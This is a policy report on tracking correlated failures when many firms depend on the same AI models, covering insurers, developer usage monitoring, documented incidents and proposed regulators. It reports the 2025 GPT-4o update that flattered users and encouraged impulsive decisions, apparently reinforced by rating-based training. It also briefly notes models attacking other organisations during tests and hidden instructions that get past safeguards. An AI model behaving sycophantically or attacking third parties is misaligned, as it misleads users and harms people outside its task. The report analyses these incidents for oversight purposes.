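Trout and colleagues list figures that nobody systematically tracks, such as the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three developers, the same cloud companies, or the same tools and data sources. They cite an estimate that three developers account for over 80% of deployments. But an insurer cannot apply a market average to its own customers. If it specialises in law firms and most of them buy the same research assistant, nearly all of its policies could depend on one model.

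Counting suppliers can mislead an insurer in either direction. Counting developers may overstate the risk because each developer offers several models that can fail in different ways. Counting software companies may understate it because two companies' services can run on the same model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. Many software companies also keep a backup model from another developer, according to Trout and colleagues. The backup helps in an outage but may not correct errors that both models make.

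Even a good questionnaire would leave gaps. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 policyholders name model A, 350 name other models and 250 do not know. The insurer's exposure to model A could be from $400 million to $650 million. After the CrowdStrike outage, Guy Carpenter could use software that estimates which companies depend on a given product. Similar tools may have trouble detecting a foundation model inside another company's software, because the model often leaves no sign visible to outsiders.

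Insurers also use foundation models, for example to read claim documents. If an insurer and its policyholders use the same model, one failure could both cause claims and delay their payment. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* adds that a change to a model could prompt several insurers to revise their reserves or cover at the same time.

Insurers also need to know how a model fails. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report by Pocock, its head of cyber security, on AI models that developers release only to selected partners. Pocock argues that insurers need to understand how models behave in practice and that current tests are inadequate for this. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists the report's criticisms, including that the tests do not measure whether failures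 could hit many insured companies at once, and that developers who train for the same narrow tests may make their models behave more alike.

Pocock also warned that insurers who cannot test a model may charge for uncertainty instead of actual risk (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). One broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance. At that price, a group of insurers could test 30 models for about $150,000, so cost is not the main obstacle to testing. The insurers would also have to check which questions the models got wrong in common, and they would need the developer's consent to include a restricted model.

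### Exclusions and new policies

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective 1 January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, most of them using Verisk's wording. CSIS also cites an April report in *The Information* that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

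The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, with wording that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurers may not use every exclusion they get approved, though. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it.

Other insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has offered one since 2018 that pays if a system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers up to $25 million in losses from poor performance and false output, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Some products leave out the businesses most exposed to a shared model. AXA XL's generative AI cover, for example, applies to companies that develop or deploy their own models but not to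 users of outside services such as ChatGPT.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials and filings. In cases where insurers took a visible position on a threat, they claimed to cover it 52.7% of the time, excluded it 19.7% of the time and were unclear 27.5% of the time. The paper treats the 52.7% as an upper limit because advertised cover may differ from the contract. It found no public product that covers losses caused by a shared model across many insurers' customers.

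### Whether insurance will reveal shared dependence or hide it

Insurance prices could reveal when many firms depend on the same model. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example holds enough capital to cover a one-in-200-year loss, at a cost of 8% a year. If losses are independent, it needs to charge about $11,500 per policy to cover expected claims and the cost of capital. If 600 policyholders share one fault, the average rises to about $58,000, even though each policyholder's own chance of a loss is the same. The insurer could charge customers of the popular model more, which would give firms a reason to ask which model their suppliers use.

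Some insurers already ask for useful information. Beazley's underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, ask structured questions about AI governance. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests that the regular reporting under Munich Re's policy could reveal a cluster of underperforming systems early.

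An insurer that excludes all AI losses has much less reason to collect this information. If a policy excludes losses from any alleged use of AI, the insurer can reject a claim without finding out which model caused the loss. It would still have to identify the model to apply an exclusion for failures at a named developer.

The history of cyber insurance gives some reason for pessimism. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on better security. They set shallow requirements for customers and enforced them inconsistently. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will grow, as it did for cyber risk. Both accounts could be right, because insurers can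 build a profitable market without learning much about shared models.

On present evidence, insurers are more likely to hide shared dependence than reveal it. Any US insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt its exclusions, while the policies that collect detailed AI data are new and have low limits. This could change if customers demand more cover, since an insurer cannot safely raise its limits without knowing how many policies one fault could affect. Even then, it might keep its findings secret to gain an advantage over competitors. Outsiders could learn little from premiums alone, because premiums also depend on each customer's size, industry and safeguards.

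### What supervisors could add

Insurance supervisors could require every insurer to state whether each policy covers AI losses. Lloyd's began requiring this of the insurers in its market for cyber losses in 2019. CSIS wants US state regulators to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI, and to compile a national map of the gaps in cover. Each state regulator now sees only the filings in its own state. The map would show which losses businesses cannot insure, but it would not identify the AI models involved.

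To see the combined exposure across insurers, supervisors would need each insurer to report its exposure to each model in a common format. If 20 insurers each had $300 million in policies that depended on model A, a supervisor could see a combined exposure of $6 billion that no insurer could see alone. Trout and colleagues recommend that the governing council of Lloyd's track AI exposure across its market and model the accumulation risk.

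They also want supervisors such as the UK's PRA to commission AI disaster scenarios. The US Federal Insurance Office already asks insurers each year to model a particular terrorist attack, so it could choose one that involves AI. Either exercise would require insurers to find out which policies a shared failure could affect, though neither would cover every sector's use of AI.

### Public backstops for the largest losses

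A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of a loss that is too large for private insurers. The UK helped create one for terrorism in 1993, after bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market, and the US followed in 2002. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They warn that the US terrorism backstop works in practice as a subsidy and may reduce the incentive to prevent losses.

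CSIS prefers the model that the US has used for nuclear accidents since 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer after a large accident, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond both. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, the government would pay $9.5 billion of a $30 billion disaster.

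Nuclear accidents are easier to define than AI failures because the US has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. Somebody would then have an official duty to decide whether many losses had one cause. No organization has that duty across all sectors today.

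But that duty would begin only after a disaster, and the certifier could miss losses that insurers had excluded. If the threshold counted only insured losses, a fault could cost businesses $30 billion without triggering the backstop. The US terrorism programme partly addresses this problem by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover.

Insurers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay the insurer when a defined event occurs. Insurers already use them for hurricanes, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no accepted measure that could trigger a payout when a shared model fails. The length of an outage is easy to record but may have little to do with insured losses.

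### How well insurers could keep watch

Insurers can see across sectors, since one company may insure banks, clinics and freight firms, but each sees only its own customers. Reinsurers, brokers and modelling firms see more, but they depend on the data insurers collect. Insurers also have little interest in harms that nobody can sue over, such as small errors spread across millions of people.

Of all the groups watching for correlated risks, insurers have the most developed ways to measure them, because they express shared dependence as an amount of money. For AI, insurers don't know which model each customer uses or how often different models fail together, and their methods need both. Their reason to get this information is financial, not a public mandate, and it weakens once they exclude the risk from their policies.

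Insurers can influence customers by charging more, demanding safeguards or refusing cover, but they cannot order a developer to correct a model. They may also find it difficult to recover their costs from the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If 600 policyholders each paid $50,000 a year under such terms, together they could recover at most $30 million of a $600 million loss.

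Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get usage data directly from developers and cloud companies. An insurer could then check a customer's answers against records of which models the customer's systems had called.

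## Model developers: what they can see across their customers

Every request to a hosted model passes through the computers of the company that runs it, which gives that company usage data. A developer that runs its own model receives requests from banks, clinics and freight firms, while each of those customers sees only its own. A cloud company that rents out the same model has a similar view of its own customers, but only the developer also knows when and how the model changed. If date errors rise in three industries in the week after an update, only the developer could connect the errors to the update from its own records.

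### What usage data contain and how Clio summarises them

The record of a request can include the account, the time, the model version, the customer's text, the model's answer and any error message. Chat products also collect ratings, such as a thumbs-down on a bad answer. Many businesses instead use an API, which lets their software send requests directly to the model. In that case the account often belongs to a software company, and the model developer may not know which clinics or shops use that company's product.

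Developers cannot simply read these records, because conversations contain personal and business secrets and people send millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to summarise conversations so that its staff do not have to read them.

Clio first uses a model to extract a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. It converts the topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and uses these numbers to group the conversations. A model then generates a title and summary for each group from a sample of its conversations. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad category such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedy.

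Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a developer could afford to do this every day.

Clio instructs the models that write the summaries to leave out private details. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from summaries of this kind. Clio also treats details that identify a small business as private, so its ordinary output would not show which firms depend on a model.

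Clio has revealed patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the pattern led investigators to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

A developer could look for shared faults in much the same way. It could have a model note whether users corrected an answer and what the mistake was, then watch for groups that grow after an update. Tamkin and colleagues do not describe such a search, and it could miss a rare fault. If 40 out of 10 million conversations include a complaint about swapped dates, a random sample of 1 million would contain about four. Clio would discard a group that small if the minimum were 50 conversations, the example *CLIOPATRA* gives. Anthropic drops the minimum when it investigates misuse, and it would have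 to do the same for errors.

### What developers publish

Developers publish only a small part of what they learn. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, shows which work tasks people bring to Claude, and since September 2025 it has also covered some business use through the API. OpenAI published a study of how consumers use ChatGPT that same month. These reports can show that many people use a model for programming, but they do not identify the firms that depend on it or show how often its answers are wrong. One reason for such caution, according to Tamkin and colleagues, is that competitors can learn about a developer's customers from usage data.

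Both companies also report on malicious use. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Other developers and possible victims can act on such reports. But the reports are about people who misuse a model, so they would not normally cover mistakes the model makes for honest customers.

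### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. User approval had probably also helped to cause the fault, because the update included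 a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from its monitoring, which included user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

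OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems of this kind, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A company whose staff relied on ChatGPT that weekend therefore had little reason to suspect a model change if they received odd advice.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were harder to find because they came from the systems that run Claude and affected only some requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use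 Google's AI chips, which corrupted some answers from three models. The third was a hidden defect in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users noticed the problems first, but their reports initially looked like normal variation in answer quality. Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic said the resulting mix of complaints did not point to one cause.

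Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the earliest bug to 5 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in early September and on 9 September, five weeks after that bug appeared, posted details of two bugs it had already fixed. It said detailed reports from users had helped it isolate them. It published a full technical explanation on 17 September.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy. The programmer Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic was relying on broad tests of the model when it seemed to lack automatic checks on individual pieces of its software.

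### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users again alerted Anthropic to faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later step as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, and this reduced the quality of its code.

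Anthropic had begun to investigate complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the faults through its tests or its staff's use of the product. An unrelated change to the display hid the reasoning bug in most sessions. The length limit passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in performance on one measure. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

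The API was unaffected, so other companies' products that used the same models through it did not have these faults. An analyst who sorted incident reports only by model would have wrongly looked for the cause in the models.

### Why developers can miss faults in their own data

The documented faults lasted far longer than a typical outage:

| Problem | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Flattering update to ChatGPT, April 2025 | about 5 days |
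| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | 30 days |
| Corrupted Claude answers, August 2025 | 8 days |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code, March 2026 | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | 15 days |
| Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | 4 days |
| Claude outage, 23 November 2026 | 78 minutes |

The last row comes from *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, a tracker that also quotes Anthropic's notices. The outage affected Claude's website, API and programming agent, but Anthropic identified the cause within eight minutes of announcing an investigation. Unlike a poor answer, a failed request produces an error message that a computer can count.

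A fault can go unnoticed even in a very large amount of feedback. Suppose that 10,000 firms each send a model 1,000 requests a day, users flag one answer in 1,000 as bad, and a bug triples the rate of flags on 2% of requests. The average firm goes from 1 flag a day to 1.04, a change it cannot notice. The developer's daily total rises from 10,000 to 10,400.

If the total varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 100 a day and the rise of 400 would stand out. But feedback also changes with the day of the week and the mix of users. If those changes routinely move the total by 500, the rise is easy to overlook. If the bug is confined to a few servers, sorting the flags by server makes it obvious, because those servers together normally produce 200 flags a day and now produce 600. Outsiders do not know which server each flag came from, and the developer's staff still have to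 think of sorting by it.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the assistant from SpaceXAI, had overlapping outages on 3 September, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). In *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*, Kapoor (2026) reported that more than 43,000 users had complained of ChatGPT problems on Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports. That figure counts only people who complained, so it understates how many lost access.

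OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* points out that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres. It also relays speculation that people who lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. No common cause has been publicly confirmed.

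If the Memphis outage did bring down both Claude and Grok, a firm that kept one as a backup for the other would have lost both. Customers could see that several services had failed, but not why. Duke University's IT office added Claude's problems to its status page about two hours after Anthropic's first notice (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot judge their systemic risk when several suppliers fail together and nobody establishes whether the failures had a common cause.

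### What developers cannot see

Anthropic has agreed not to retain some organisations' data, and it excludes those organisations from Clio even when using Clio for safety investigations. Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to want such agreements, so a developer may know least about the deployments where errors would do the most harm.

Those investigations also cover only part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and Amazon says it does not share its customers' prompts with model developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer may see none of the requests. A developer also cannot tell from its usage data which of its model's errors rival models share.

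Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyses conversations, not their effects in the world. If a model changes 3 April to 4 March in a clinic's booking system, the usage record contains a valid date and no complaint, and the patient misses the scan weeks later. People exposed the faults in ChatGPT and Claude because they read the answers and objected, but when a company's software passes a model's answers straight to another program, there may be nobody reading them.

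### The cost of announcing a fault

A developer that finds a fault can correct it without telling customers, which stops new errors at little cost but leaves earlier ones in place. A lender that rejected applicants because of faulty summaries will not reopen those cases unless somebody tells it about the fault. Announcing the fault lets customers correct past decisions, but the developer risks refunds, lost sales and legal claims, while most of the benefit goes to its customers and the people they serve.

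Even an honest notice may be hard to use. Anthropic's incident log listed the dates and models affected by the bugs of August 2025, but it included no way to identify the affected answers. A company that had used Claude for thousands of decisions that month would have had to check them all or accept the risk.

Silence can also harm a developer. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that Anthropic's slow explanation encouraged speculation, and that programmers need information during an incident instead of a detailed account weeks later. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers when it published its explanation. A developer whose customers can easily switch to a rival has a good reason to explain a problem before others do.

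Liability can also encourage openness, since a developer that knew about a dangerous fault and said nothing would probably look worse in court than one that had warned its customers. However, a public notice gives claimants evidence. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals, and a developer's contracts may limit what business customers can recover.

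Both arguments are strongest when outsiders are likely to discover the fault anyway. Users had complained about the ChatGPT and Claude faults before the developers explained them, so these cases are not evidence of what a developer does when only it knows about a fault. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. These disclosures are better evidence of candour, though the organisations might have discovered the attacks themselves.

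### Sharing information between developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. This could help developers find vulnerabilities that their models share. For example, if one developer finds a hidden instruction that gets past its model's safeguards, the others can test their own models against it before criminals do.

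The agreement is less useful for ordinary errors. The forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, so an error such as swapping dates is unlikely to qualify. Members share information with one another, but a hospital or bank that uses their models has no right to receive it.

Competition law also limits what developers can share with each other. If rivals exchanged customer lists or detailed sales figures, regulators might suspect them of dividing up the market. Someone would need that information to work out which sectors depend on which models, and a public authority could collect it from each developer without showing it to the others.

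### Proposals to report deployment data to authorities

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, propose reporting of this kind so that authorities know which companies build on a model, how people use it and what harm results. Developers could report which companies build on their models, by sector and country, without handing over any conversations. An authority could then see, for example, that most of a country's hospitals relied on one model before anything went wrong.

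There is a precedent in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics regularly receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes it for economic research. When Stein and Dunlop wrote in June 2024, governments had no comparable access to data on AI. The EU's AI Office has since gained the power to request information from developers, but a request about a suspected problem does not provide a regular supply of data.

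A reporting duty would have to cover cloud companies as well. Suppose 300 hospitals depend on one model, 60 through the developer's own service and 240 through cloud companies. The developer's report would show only the first 60. The software companies between the model and the hospitals might also have to report.

Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, and mention the option of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. They note that companies treat much of this information as commercially sensitive and have declined to commit to sharing it voluntarily. A legal duty to share it is therefore more realistic than an appeal for cooperation, and limiting that duty to counts of users by sector and model version would avoid most of the privacy problem.

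### How developers meet the four requirements

Model developers have a better view across firms and sectors than anyone else monitoring these risks, but each sees only its own models and the customers whose data it receives. Developers can measure the effect of an update directly by asking the old and new versions the same questions. To measure how much failures at different firms coincide, they would also need customers to report which answers were wrong.

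Model developers have a weak mandate to look for faults that many customers share. Some laws require them to report serious incidents, but not to conduct a general search of usage data for shared faults. Developers look for these faults to protect their products and users, and largely decide for themselves how much to publish.

A developer can correct a hosted model faster than any regulator could. OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. But a developer can't correct downloaded copies or undo decisions that customers have already made. A correction also reaches every customer at once, so any new problem it introduces can affect all of them. OpenAI spread its rollback over 24 hours partly to avoid introducing new problems.

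## Who could be given the job: the proposals compared

A developer can correct a shared fault in about a day, but only after someone recognises that it is shared. An invented case shows how this can go unnoticed even when most people involved do their jobs well.

### A fault at forty banks and eight hospitals

In the invented case, a developer releases version 12 of its model on a Monday morning. The new version sometimes confuses minutes and hours when it works out how much time has passed.

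Forty EU banks use a fraud filter that runs on the model. The filter now sometimes treats two card payments made five hours apart, in Lyon and Milan, as five minutes apart and rejects the second. Eight hospitals use another company's triage software, which ranks emergency patients with the same model. The software can treat chest pain that began 40 minutes ago as if it began 40 hours ago, which moves the patient down the queue.

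Each bank normally gets 100 complaints a day about rejected payments and now gets 150. In the first hour, that means about six complaints instead of four, so nobody notices. By Tuesday evening, each bank has had about 300 complaints instead of 200 and calls the company that sells the filter. That company hears from dozens of banks, traces the errors to elapsed times, and by Friday evening has changed the filter so that ordinary software calculates those times. It also sends the developer a support request, and the developer adds the bug to its list for version 13.

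Each hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day. The triage software used to misrank 2% of them and now misranks 2.5%, or one more patient a day. Each hospital checks 50 rankings a week, too few to show the change clearly even after six months. Combining the checks from all eight hospitals would reveal it, but nobody does this.

| | First hour | First week | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and the filter's supplier | Nothing unusual | A shared fault, which the supplier works around | A closed case |
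| Financial supervisors | Nothing | Incident reports from a few large banks, all about one filter | An entry in the yearly incident statistics |
| Hospitals and the triage supplier | Nothing unusual | A few odd rankings, which nurses overrule | Two cases of serious harm with no clear cause |
| Medical-device authorities | Nothing | Nothing | One report each, in two countries, about the triage software |
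| Insurers | Nothing | Nothing | A few claims, probably at different insurers |
| EU AI Office | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer learns of the harm and reports it |
| Developer | Normal traffic | A support request about elapsed times | A bug that version 13 corrects |

That first Friday is the chance to connect the two sectors. The filter's supplier knows that version 12 gets times wrong, but doesn't know that hospitals depend on that version. Financial supervisors have reports about a fraud filter, and medical-device authorities will later have reports about triage software, but none of these reports includes the model's name. The developer could warn all its customers but treats the request as one customer's problem.

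Version 13 arrives after six months, by which time the hospitals have misranked about 1,460 extra patients. If the triage company had heard about the fault on Friday and made the same change as the filter's supplier, the number would have been about 40.

### An international board modelled on the FSB

The best-known proposal for a new institution is in *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). Ian Bremmer runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman then led the developer Inflection AI. They wanted governments to look for AI's threats to global stability without stifling innovation, much as financial authorities do for markets, and called this "technoprudentialism".

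Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arrangement to keep the US and China out of an uncontrolled AI race, and a Geotechnology Stability Board. The board would pool expertise from national regulators to prevent AI crises or respond to them. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to systemically important banks. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

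They argue for a global body because AI models cross borders easily, companies can shelter behind the country where they are registered, and one badly governed country or company can undo everyone else's work. They also want oversight at every stage from chip production to end use, which comes close to looking across deployments.

The comparison with the FSB is weakest on access to information. The FSB's members include supervisors that can demand answers from banks. Few countries have an authority that can require hospitals, shops and freight companies to disclose which AI models they use, so the new board would have little information to combine. Its focus on geopolitical stability would also exclude smaller failures, such as misranked patients at eight hospitals. The FSB has no power comparable to taking down models, so governments would first have to agree to give the new board that power.

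Bremmer and Suleyman would let technology companies take part in decisions, though states would keep a final veto. They acknowledge the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies get an authority to serve their interests. A participating developer could supply usage data that governments lack, but it would also help decide whether its own model was a problem.

The UN has since taken up parts of the idea. Its advisory body on AI, which included Bremmer, mentioned a "techno-prudential" model in its interim report of December 2023, and in 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel. The panel assesses existing research, so it could explain why models make similar mistakes, but it would not learn of a new fault in a particular model, such as version 12 confusing minutes and hours.

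On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is a call to negotiate, so it does not yet assign anyone to compare deployments. The negotiators could add that task, or at least agree on a common way to identify models in incident reports.

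### A wider remit for financial authorities

Governments could instead build on institutions that already look for correlated risk. The proposals from Weistroffer and the UK's Treasury Committee cover only finance, but a wider remit would let financial authorities track a shared model's use in other sectors.

A modest version would extend the rules for critical third parties. A designated developer would have to tell financial supervisors about any serious fault in a model that banks use, whichever customer found it. If a hospital had discovered the fault in version 12 first, the banks would have received a warning. But hospitals wouldn't benefit when a bank found the fault first unless the law also required supervisors to pass the warning on. Bank supervisors work under strict secrecy rules, so this would require a specific legal exemption.

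A more ambitious version would make a body like the ESRB responsible for shared AI risks across the whole economy. Central banks employ people who model joint losses, they have run stress tests for years, and in many countries the law protects them from ministers' instructions. But they have no expertise in triage, and hospitals don't answer to them. They would probably also rank dangers by their cost to the financial system, which would give very little weight to 1,460 misranked patients.

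This could also put central banks' independence at risk. Voters accept that unelected central bankers set interest rates partly because the task is narrow. If the same officials influenced which software hospitals buy, politicians would have a good argument for taking more control over them.

### A cross-sector unit in an AI regulator or security agency

An AI regulator oversees developers, so it matters less which sector a fault appears in. The EU's AI Office can already question the developers of the most advanced models and test what they release. It has no explicit duty to match reports from different sectors and no staff assigned to do it.

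The unit itself need not cost much. A draft law that members of the US Congress released in June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026). If an analyst costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a team of 30 would cost $7.5 million, or 7.5% of that amount. Collecting the data would probably cost more than analysing it, and companies would bear much of the cost of collection.

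Independence is a bigger difficulty, because an AI regulator often belongs to a government that also wants its AI industry to grow. If the unit found that most of a country's hospitals depended on one model, the finding might embarrass the ministry that had encouraged them to buy it. A legal duty to publish findings would make it harder for ministers to suppress them.

In the US, another candidate is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already works with sectors from banking to healthcare. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for AI. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools to protect models and data centres against cascading cyber threats. CISA would be well placed to warn several sectors about a hidden instruction that fools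 their AI assistants. It would need a broader mandate to deal with version 12, because there was no attack.

### Three plans in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three plans for a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each plan would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence* bill also proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the same department.

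Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the plan with the most detailed public description. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains the July 2026 version, under which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive reports of critical safety incidents and keep a public registry of large developers. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would continuously assess their safety measures and could see their unredacted records at any time.

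The registry in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would list developers, but not the firms that use their models. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also too narrow for most correlated failures. It is almost the same as the definition in California and New York, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "arising from a single incident".

Version 12 did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control. Even if its rankings had caused serious injuries to 60 patients, the injuries would have been spread across eight hospitals and six months, so the developer's lawyers could argue that no single incident had reached the threshold. The bill's emergency orders, which let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model temporarily, depend on the same definition.

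The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current plans overrides stronger state laws, and the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. States would therefore keep some freedom to ask for details that federal reports leave out, such as the model's version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would verify the developers' work. A test before release would have caught the fault in version 12 only if it had included questions about elapsed time.

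Schiff's earlier reasoning suggests how such organisations could help after release. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. A monitor with access to support requests might have seen the request about elapsed times and asked which other customers had the same problem. But each monitor would see only one developer's customers, and someone would have to tell the monitor to look for ordinary faults as well as catastrophic dangers.

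The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its outline in November. The outline includes mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself and that Americans' safety should not depend on a company's promise.

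Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three plans. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Because those evaluators would work for one government, they could also check rival developers' models for shared errors. The plan would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could encourage developers to look for shared faults, though perhaps not to announce them. Most of the plan's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

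None of the three plans, as described by their sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues, gives anyone the job of looking for correlated risks across deployments. Congress could add this job to any of them with little new text. One clause could require the Commerce Department to compare incident reports by model and version, and another could let the department collect user counts by sector from developers and cloud companies.

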